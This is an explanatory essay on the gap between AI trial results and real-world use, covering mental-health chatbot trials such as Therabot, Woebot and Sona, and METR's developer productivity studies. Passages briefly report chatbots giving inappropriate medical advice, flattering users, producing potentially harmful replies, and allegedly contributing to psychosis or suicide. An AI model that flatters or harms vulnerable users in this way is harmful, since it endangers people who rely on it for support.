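Dartmouth's Therabot was the first generative mental-health chatbot with clinical results from a published trial, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and several colleagues recruited 210 adults through advertisements, gave 106 of them the chatbot and had the other 104 wait eight weeks for it. All had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. The trial's registry entry, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, lists screening questionnaires as the test for joining, although Dartmouth describes the participants as diagnosed. The team excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

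For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot. The prompts then stopped, but the group kept access for another four weeks. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after the first four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points in the chatbot group and by 2.63 on the waiting list. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more in the chatbot group. At eight weeks, symptoms of all three conditions were still lower in the chatbot group than on the waiting list.

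Dartmouth highlights a larger figure, a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. That figure compares participants with their own earlier scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Scores in the waiting-list group fell by 2.63 points in the first four weeks, which suggests that about 43% of the chatbot group's improvement over that period would have happened anyway. Participants also rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the chatbot, which may have made the chatbot look somewhat more effective than it was. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results with those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial had no therapy group.

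Staff checked the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, or roughly once for every 2,000 of the about 26,000 messages participants sent. There was about one safety intervention for every seven people, even though the team had excluded some of those at highest risk. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

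A two-week trial of Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, had similar entry criteria for its 160 adult participants. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) compares a version that used generative AI with one that followed fixed rules. Participants had to live in the United States, read and write English and own a smartphone. The team excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or an intention to act on them. Even so, the software flagged potentially concerning language from a quarter of the people who used the generative version. It withheld those messages from the AI model and offered the users helpline numbers.

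The Woebot participants were also less likely to be concerned about the use of AI (about 20%, compared with 52% in a national poll). People who distrust AI might benefit less from a chatbot, but few of them are likely to download one, so their absence probably matters less than that of people at risk of suicide.

Results have varied widely between trials, so the average effect is a poor guide to what any particular chatbot will do for its users. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations (margin of error 0.004 to 0.59). An effect of that size leaves the average person with a chatbot better off than about 62% of the control group. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably lie, ran from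 −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. Part of this spread comes from pooling very different uses. One trial tested a chatbot for reducing anxiety among students on an English course in China, and another among patients facing a knee replacement.

### Use in trials and use by the public

Trials raise engagement in several ways. Someone who has answered screening questions and signed a consent form has already made a commitment. Reminders bring back people who would have forgotten the app, and regular questionnaires draw participants' attention to their symptoms. Fleming and colleagues add that some people keep using the app to please the researchers or help others. Recruitment may also attract people who are more persistent to begin with.

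Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019), in *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement with unguided e-mental health*, measured the combined effect of all this. They compared published figures on how much people used self-guided mental-health programs in studies with data on use of the same programs outside research, taken from a panel that tracks the use of digital programs around the world. In 11 comparisons where researchers had actively recruited participants and given them questionnaires before and after the program, the median rate of use was 4.06 times the rate outside research.

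Three other papers described ordinary users, who went through none of these procedures. The ratios in those papers were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27. These are close to 1, so the panel seems to measure use fairly well, and the fourfold gap probably comes from the trials themselves. The gap could still reflect the kind of people who join trials as much as what happens to them afterwards.

The median is a rough guide to any one program, because the interquartile range of the 11 ratios was 4.49. Baumel and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on symptom severity, price or whether researchers assessed people in person, but with 11 comparisons they could have detected only large differences.

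Fleming and colleagues found figures on public use for only seven self-help programs. Depending on the program, between 0.5% and 28.6% of users finished it or kept using it for at least six weeks. In trials of online programs for depression and anxiety, between 43% and 99% of participants finished. The lowest public figure is for MoodGYM, the Australian website. There, 0.5% of public users completed an optional questionnaire in the last module, compared with 22.5% of participants in a trial. Teenagers who found MoodGYM themselves completed an average of 3.1 exercises, while those in a school-based trial completed 9.4.

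PTSD Coach, an app for people with post-traumatic stress, did much better, with 28.6% of its users remaining after three months and 10.6% after a year. People could open it at any point and use whatever they needed, whereas MoodGYM led its users through modules in order. Each month, more than 1,000 new users of PTSD Coach kept using it for at least three months, while fewer than 40 people a month completed any one of the online courses. A chatbot has no fixed sequence either, so PTSD Coach may be a better guide than MoodGYM to how long people will keep using one.

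All these programs predate generative chatbots, which might hold people's interest better. Therabot's users often started conversations without being prompted, and use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. If members of the public used it a quarter as much as the participants did, in line with the median Baumel and colleagues found, they would spend about an hour and a half with it instead of six hours. The difference of 3.5 points would shrink to about 0.9 if the benefit were proportional to time, but it probably isn't, since the first few conversations may help more than later ones.

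Nobody can check this yet, because Therabot was still available only in research studies in August 2026, according to Valley News. The version of Woebot used in the 2025 trial was not available to the public either.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) studied Sona, a generative chatbot for mental well-being, with two groups of adults recruited through websites that find research participants. Clinicians tried to contact participants who reported suicidal thoughts. Among those they never reached, 30% in the first group and 25% in the second were still using Sona at least 30 days later. For PTSD Coach, 42% of public users were still using the app after a month. The groups are too different for a fair comparison, but these figures give no reason to think that generative AI has stopped people from abandoning mental-health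 apps.

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a longer trial, in which access to a generative chatbot for a year did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers. About one in eight women have depressive symptoms around the time of birth, according to *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026). If a chatbot offered to all mothers lowered depression scores by 3.5 points in that eighth and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.4 points, which a trial could easily miss. A trial of people chosen for their symptoms, like Therabot's, avoids this dilution, but its result applies only to people with symptoms.

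### Who comes without being recruited

Surveys suggest that a large minority of adults have used AI for emotional support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which 24% of adults had used a language model for this purpose, and another in which 35% used AI tools for it at least once a week. The second figure is higher even though it counts only people who did so at least weekly, so the surveys must have differed in whom they reached or what they counted as support. A third survey found that 49% of Americans with a past or present mental-health condition had used AI for support.

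Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who had used a chatbot for their mental health, along with 73 psychology students. Of the public group, 87% had used ChatGPT. No respondent mentioned Woebot or Wysa, another therapy chatbot, perhaps because neither is available in Dutch. Trials of purpose-built chatbots therefore differ from practice in the product as well as the people, because few of the people surveyed use the products tested.

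Frequency of use also varied far more than in a trial with daily prompts. In the public group, 16% talked to a chatbot about their mental health every day, 27% every week and 22% rarely. Most of the students rarely did. Bernaerts and colleagues found that 80% of the public group thought the conversations were helpful, and 11% had had a bad experience, such as feeling misunderstood or being flattered too much. Like satisfaction with medical chatbots, these opinions do not show whether anyone's symptoms improved.

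The sample was self-selected, like those in the trials. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited the public group through LinkedIn, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures. This would miss people who had tried a chatbot once and forgotten it, and people too unwell to answer a survey. More than three quarters of those who reported their gender were women, but an American survey that the paper cites found that users were more likely to be young, Black and male. Nobody yet has a reliable description of the target population to compare with a trial's participants.

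### Does heavy use cause distress?

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial in 2025 in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. On average, participants were less lonely at the end, but everyone had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have become less lonely without one. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less.

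In a companion analysis, OpenAI used software to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of people had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence.

In the trial, researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. In the Belgian survey, by contrast, 18% of the public group said their conversations about mental health typically lasted more than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot, who are the main concern.

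Neither study shows that heavy use causes loneliness, because the participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial's analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with part of this problem, but people's lives also change during a study. A participant might go through a divorce in the second week, talk to ChatGPT every evening and end the month lonelier. An analysis that adjusts only for loneliness at the start would count this person as evidence that heavy use does harm, even if the conversations helped.

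Both explanations could be true, since someone who turns to a chatbot when lonely may then see friends less often. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, for example by limiting daily use for half the participants. The Therabot trial randomized access, and the group with access improved more. Participants used the chatbot for about seven minutes a day on average over the eight weeks. This is some evidence that light use of a purpose-built chatbot does not worsen symptoms on average, at least among people who passed a screening.

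Comparing people by what they chose to do can be misleading, as a British trial shows. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, recruited 2,302 UK adults for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and they had improved more than those who had not followed it. But people in the control group who had followed advice about their hobbies had improved at least as much. Some people may be more inclined both to act on suggestions and to report feeling better, whatever the suggestions are.

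In the randomized comparison, the group given personal advice had slightly lower well-being than the control group right after the conversation, and about the same at follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that discussing a personal problem with AI was no better than chatting about hobbies. The trial could not show whether either kind of conversation is better than none.

The participants were representative of the UK population, but the people who ask a chatbot for personal advice are not a random sample of it. Luettgau and colleagues put them at up to 20% of those who use language models, and they already have a problem they want help with. The study required its participants to think of one, and they mostly raised fairly minor matters. Someone with a pressing problem could gain more from good advice or lose more from bad advice. Advice may also matter more over many conversations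 than in a single one. Luettgau and colleagues warn against applying their findings to vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for a long time.

### Harms too rare for a trial to show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The Therabot and Woebot trials would have excluded many of them.

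These figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, since any product with so many users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. But Luettgau and colleagues mention prominent cases in which people allege that conversations with a chatbot contributed to psychotic episodes or suicide. If ChatGPT made matters worse for only 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people.

A small trial can easily miss a harm of this kind. If a harm strikes a proportion *p* of users, the probability that none of *n* participants suffers it is

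(1 − *p*)^*n*

If no cases of a harm occur among *n* people, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the one that gives a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For a rare harm, that rate is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation called the rule of three. With no cases among 106 people, the size of Therabot's chatbot group, a trial could not rule out a rate of 3 ÷ 106, or about 2.8%.

| People observed without a case | Highest plausible rate | Cases at that rate among a million users |
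|---|---|---|
| 81 (Woebot's generative version, no serious adverse events) | 3.7% | 37,000 |
| 106 (a group the size of Therabot's) | 2.8% | 28,300 |
| 2,302 (UK advice trial, no reports of harmful or distressing content) | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 30,000 (imaginary trial) | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rates may be far lower, or zero. The table shows only which rates can be ruled out with each number of people, and it covers only the study period, which was two weeks for Woebot and one conversation in the UK trial. The UK team had also trained software to block harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

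The rule also holds only if future users have the same risk as the participants, so it does not cover excluded groups such as people with psychosis. An average can hide harm to such a group even after release. If 99% of users improved by 3.5 points and 1% got worse by 10, the average improvement would still be 3.4 points.

Counting cases is not enough either, because people get worse for many reasons. In the UK trial, about 6% to 8% of people in each group developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, by the follow-up. Without a control group, someone might have blamed the advice for these cases. Detecting a rare harm by comparing groups takes a very large trial. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1 case in 10,000 people to 2, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group.

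Close monitoring protects participants but makes a trial a poorer guide to what happens without it. The Sona study shows how much work monitoring takes. In its first group, 13% of 624 people reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In the second group, made up of people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% of 650 did. The study's questions cover much milder thoughts than the suicidal planning in OpenAI's estimate. None of the 22 people in the first group who completed a fuller assessment with a clinician was thinking of suicide at the time.

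OpenAI's estimate may still miss people, because it relies on what they write. In the second Sona group, 234 alerts came from questionnaires and only 50 from conversations.

Clinicians tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average, but reached only 31% of those flagged in the first group and 42% in the second. One person they could not reach at first had concrete plans for suicide a month later, and the clinician arranged for someone to check on them in person. In the second group, 26.5% of participants triggered at least one alert within 30 days. At that rate, a product with a million similar users would have about 265,000 people to contact in a month, far more than a research team would have to contact in a trial with 106 participants.

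### Users who might gain more than the participants did

Screening and recruitment could also make a trial understate the benefit. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 70% of people with mental disorders get no professional treatment. Jacobson says the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. A chatbot could make a larger difference to someone who would otherwise get no help than to someone who already sees a therapist.

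The argument is sound, but it may not favour ordinary users over Therabot's participants. Almost 75% of the chatbot group were receiving no medication or other treatment, so the trial's result already comes mostly from people without other care. In the Belgian survey, 42% of the public group were in psychological treatment and another 40% had been in the past. Of the people Sona's clinicians reached, 72% in the first group and 60% in the second said they were already getting mental-health care or support.

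Suppose a chatbot improved symptoms by 4 points in people with no other care and by 1 point in people with other care. The average improvement would be 3.3 points in a group like Therabot's and 2.7 among people like the Belgian users. But the Belgian survey may have attracted people interested in therapy, and the first Sona group was open only to people with a job or health insurance. Both probably missed many people with the least access to care. A third of the Belgian public group said they used a chatbot partly because it was free or cheaper than professional help.

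Ordinary users may also gain more because they can choose when to use a chatbot. Someone who opens one at three in the morning probably needs to talk, but a daily prompt arrives whether or not the person does. In the Belgian survey, constant availability was the most common reason for using a chatbot. People with severe symptoms also have more room to improve than people with mild ones, though they may need help that a chatbot cannot give.

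A chatbot's effect on people already in treatment may depend on whether it supports or contradicts their therapist. Some Belgian users said the chatbot helped them between sessions. But 64% of those in treatment had not told their therapist about the conversations, so the therapist could not correct bad advice or build on good advice.

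## Programmers who would not work without AI

A trial can understate a tool's benefit if the people who gain most from it refuse to take part. This happened to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, when it studied how AI affects programmers' speed. Its first trial found that AI slowed them down. During its second, more and more programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, as the trial required, and METR concluded that the new figures were unreliable.

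### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. All regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. On 136 tasks the developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none, and on the other 110 they could not use generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

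Because tasks vary so much in length, the analysis used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 for tasks where AI was allowed and 0 for the rest, and the percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1. Before adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed, but those tasks happened to be somewhat harder. After adjusting for difficulty, they took 19% longer (margin of error 2% to 39%).

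The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the study predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

### To whom the 19% applied

The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Someone who knows a project that well needs less help, and much of what they know is not written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it, and that the model had no access to this information. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they seemed to lose more time on the kinds of task they knew best.

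Studies of other programmers and tasks have mostly found gains. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, reports that developers with AI completed about 26% more tasks in randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers in those trials adopted the tools more readily and gained more from them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of AI coding assistants, also found that junior developers seem to benefit more, while results for senior developers conflict. The effect of AI therefore probably depends on experience, and METR had studied very experienced developers.

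Becker and colleagues warned against generalising and said they had not shown that AI fails to speed up most developers, but many readers remembered only the measured slowdown. Birchtree's blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the study as showing that developers who used AI were 20% slower than those who didn't. This leaves out who the developers were and gets the design wrong, since the same people worked with and without AI. Marcus, in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, was more careful, and called the result a serious blow to generative AI *if* it was general and replicable.

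There was little reason to expect the METR study's result to apply generally. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that AI's effect varies between groups of developers as much as effects vary from trial to trial in medicine and economics. If so, a repeat of the study, even with the same AI tools, could plausibly find anything from developers taking 55% less time with AI to their taking 193% more.

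Even within the trial, conclusions about subgroups were fragile. The only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. Then a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. Including that developer's tasks reduced the estimated gain to about zero.

### The second study

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. By then many programmers had moved to coding agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task after a short instruction. METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

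| | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the last two results speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both results are compatible with no change.

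Better tools may explain only part of the change from +19% to −18%, because only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and those 10 had also had months to get better at using AI. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, where the first trial suggested that AI should help more, yet the new developers' estimated gain as a group was smaller than that of the returning developers. The margins of error are so wide that this difference could easily be due to chance.

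This study was misread too. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

### Developers and tasks that stayed out

METR distrusts these results mainly because of two kinds of selection. First, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but wrote that they really liked using AI. Becker and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in 2025, when a participant said after the first trial that they would probably not join another.

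Second, the programmers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows the effect on the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time to 1.9 hours on six of them and to 0.8 hours on the other four.

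| Tasks submitted | Time without AI | Time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 hours | 14.6 hours | −27% |
| Two of the four high-gain tasks withheld | 16 hours | 13.0 hours | −19% |
| All four high-gain tasks withheld | 12 hours | 11.4 hours | −5% |

Each figure is correct for the tasks submitted, and more participants would not help if they all withheld the same kind of task.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose AI saves 4% on each of nine two-hour tasks and cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to 2. The developer's total working time falls from 38 hours to about 19, but a trial without the tenth task would show a saving of 4%.

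METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour for the second study, which probably increased both kinds of selection. A developer who would put up with a tedious afternoon for $150 an hour may not do so for $50. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more than the lower pay.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. In the first trial, by contrast, developers left about as many tasks unfinished without AI (7) as with it (6). If people give up on the slowest tasks when they cannot use AI, the tasks they do finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

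Agents made it hard to measure the time developers spent on a task, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and an hour with an agent, but the developer is busy with it for only 20 minutes of that hour. Recording the full hour gives a saving of 33%, and recording the 20 minutes gives 78%. The second figure is closer to the labour saved, provided the developer uses the other 40 minutes well.

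### A lower bound, probably

METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. This is convincing as far as the two selections go, because people who refuse to work without a tool usually expect a lot from it. But those expectations may be wrong. Developers in the first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so some of the withheld tasks may have been ones that AI only made more pleasant. METR also believes that the selections affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

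"Lower bound" describes the likely direction of the bias, but the result is also uncertain because of chance. The new developers' result is still compatible with tasks taking 9% longer with AI.

Other things could make the study overstate the benefit. Developers who are used to AI may have become slower without it, which would inflate the measured time saving. Some Polish endoscopists may similarly have become worse at finding polyps without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers told METR that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. If they wrote fewer tests when they used AI, part of the time saved came from doing less work.

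Time saved can also exaggerate the increase in useful work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a productivity gain of 33%. The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the two, because the engineer wrote the extra pull requests only once they took less time.

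Few developers would have spent 20 hours on a minor improvement that now takes 2 with AI. If they withhold such a task from METR's trial, the estimate misses 18 hours of apparent savings but may miss much less value. METR's figures could therefore be far below the time saved on everything these developers now do, but only a little below the gain in useful work.

### Designs that avoid the refusals

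One of several solutions METR proposed is to pay developers more and run shorter, more intensive experiments, in which they might tolerate working without AI. This would probably bring back some of the missing developers and tasks. But if tasks averaged two hours, as in the first trial, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 would add about $160,000 to the cost of 800 tasks. Short experiments also leave out projects that last for weeks, where agents may help most or do the most damage.

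Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. Nobody could then withhold a task for fear of having to do it without AI. But METR expects that more people would refuse to take part, since some would have to give up AI entirely, and the estimate would be less precise because developers differ so much.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that avoided refusals by recruiting only researchers who did not yet use coding agents. From March 2026, 400 of them got free access to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. The trial excluded the keenest users, so it provides little evidence about them.

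The trial also compared two groups whose use of AI differed less than one might expect. For example, 42% of those with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of being given the tool while many people were adopting AI anyway. Such trials may soon run out of participants, since regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

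Control groups can also use AI without permission. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment on a set task, estimated that 13% of the control group had done so. This left a gap of about 70 percentage points in AI use between the groups and diluted the measured effect.

In a newer METR design, everyone has AI and participants cannot withhold tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November 2026, everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the study covers only one well-defined task, which the researchers chose.

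The pilot also measures the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast, but somebody would have to measure that first speedup. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating once how long each of 50 tasks takes without AI, then paying people to do the tasks with each new model, at very roughly $10,000 per model. This is cheap, but an error in the original estimates would carry over into every later result.

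The pilot's result also shows how quickly a trial can go out of date. Developers in the first trial did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, with models much older than these two. METR warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers.

Surveys are even easier to run and need no control group. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. They typically said they worked three times as fast and produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and heavier users reported larger gains. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group. Of the people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, METR could check the published work of two, and judged that both had exaggerated.

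Researchers can also examine people's sessions with coding agents and estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats such an estimate as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Epoch AI, a research group that has made similar estimates, points out that engineers would have built less without AI, or built it differently. Together with METR's trial, these estimates could bracket the true gain, though the range would be wide.

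### What companies' own data show

Companies can observe developers who would never join a trial. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, their employer, after the company made two coding agents available. Engineers who began using one in the first full week of January 2026 then merged 24% more pull requests than expected (margin of error 14.5% to 33.7%). The expected number was based on the earlier trend and on engineers who never used either agent.

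These early adopters are the kind of people METR was missing, and they were not typical. Engineers who already wrote more code, or whose colleagues used the agent, were more likely to try it. The comparison with non-users could be biased if, for example, the adopters had a product to finish that spring. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%). Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% gain is in addition to any gain from those tools.

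An 18% cut in task time would let a developer do about 22% more tasks in the same hours, so Microsoft's figure is close to that of METR's returning developers. The similarity may be a coincidence, because people can split their work into more pull requests without getting more done. METR avoided that problem by having developers define their tasks before randomisation.

Early adopters may also gain more than those who adopt later. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which the benefit of Cursor faded within a few months. They suggest that this was partly because later users were less keen. At Microsoft the gain lasted for the four months of the study, but that analysis followed only people who started in the first week.

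Developers can produce more code without their firm finishing more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers produced 23% more pull requests, but the firms did not complete significantly more tasks, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Colleagues have to review each pull request, and they took longer to do so and asked for more corrections. METR's trials counted the time of the developer who did the task but not the reviewer's, so a developer in such a trial could save time partly by passing work on to the reviewer.

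Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers. With the newest agents, developers saved changes to their code 180% more often than before AI, but the number of finished releases rose much less. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four app stores, but no rise in total app use.

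Some of the heaviest users of AI tools work at AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how fast the company was progressing instead of how much code it produced. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR had no comparison group without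 AI, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the assessment was published.

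## How an evaluation could predict the gap before release

METR learned by asking developers that they were holding tasks back. Other evaluators can also learn much about the gap between participants and later users by asking simple questions early, and they can calculate part of the rest. The evaluators of AI Consult, a program that checks the work of clinicians in Kenya, took many of these steps but still could not establish whether patients benefited.

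### Naming the population

An evaluator first has to decide whom the result is for, and can make large mistakes in doing so. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult. Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see patients on their own. While an officer types notes, AI Consult uses a language model that checks for mistakes in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds none, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one.

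*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool and estimated that giving it to all of Penda's officers would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year. This figure applies the measured effect, one error avoided in every 18 visits, to all of the network's 400,000 yearly visits. But the study excluded 36% of visits because the patient never saw a clinical officer or had come for something like a laboratory test or an over-the-counter medicine. If the tool has no effect at those visits, the estimate falls to about 14,000.

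When staff use a tool on patients, the evaluator has to describe both the staff and the patients, including how well the staff use AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had studied how AI changes people's performance, mostly through randomised trials. Most of these studies had recruited whoever the team could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. One researcher wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time costs too much. Another expected complete novices to gain little from generative AI at first, and perhaps much more after six months of practice.

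The target population therefore also depends on when people will use the model. One interviewee complained that studies don't distinguish between how well people use AI now and how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A trial of today's users measures only how well people use AI now, but safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it later.

Once the evaluator has named the population, they can list the characteristics most likely to modify the effect and ask about them in the same words in the trial and in a survey of likely users. They can also ask people who refuse to join the trial whether they would use the tool if it were on sale, and record the answers in the screening log that Seale and colleagues recommend. The answers would show whether the trial is losing the keenest future users, as METR's did. These steps can't account for a characteristic that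 nobody thought to record, such as the frailty that surgeons noticed in the carotid trial.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, a tool runs on live data in its intended setting, but the people making decisions do not see its output. AI Consult had a setting that did this for officers in the control group. It checked their notes too, but stored the alerts without displaying them.

A silent trial can show how accurate a tool is on local patients, how many alerts it would raise and how many cases it cannot handle. Korom and colleagues asked doctors to judge a sample of visits and compared their verdicts with the final colour of the alerts. The doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with a yellow one and 21% of those that ended with a green tick. For alerts about laboratory tests and scans, the figures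 were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colours did not indicate which visits had errors. The 29% is imprecise because few visits ended with a red alert about tests. A clinic that saw this pattern in a silent trial would have reason to rewrite the test and scan alerts before putting them into use.

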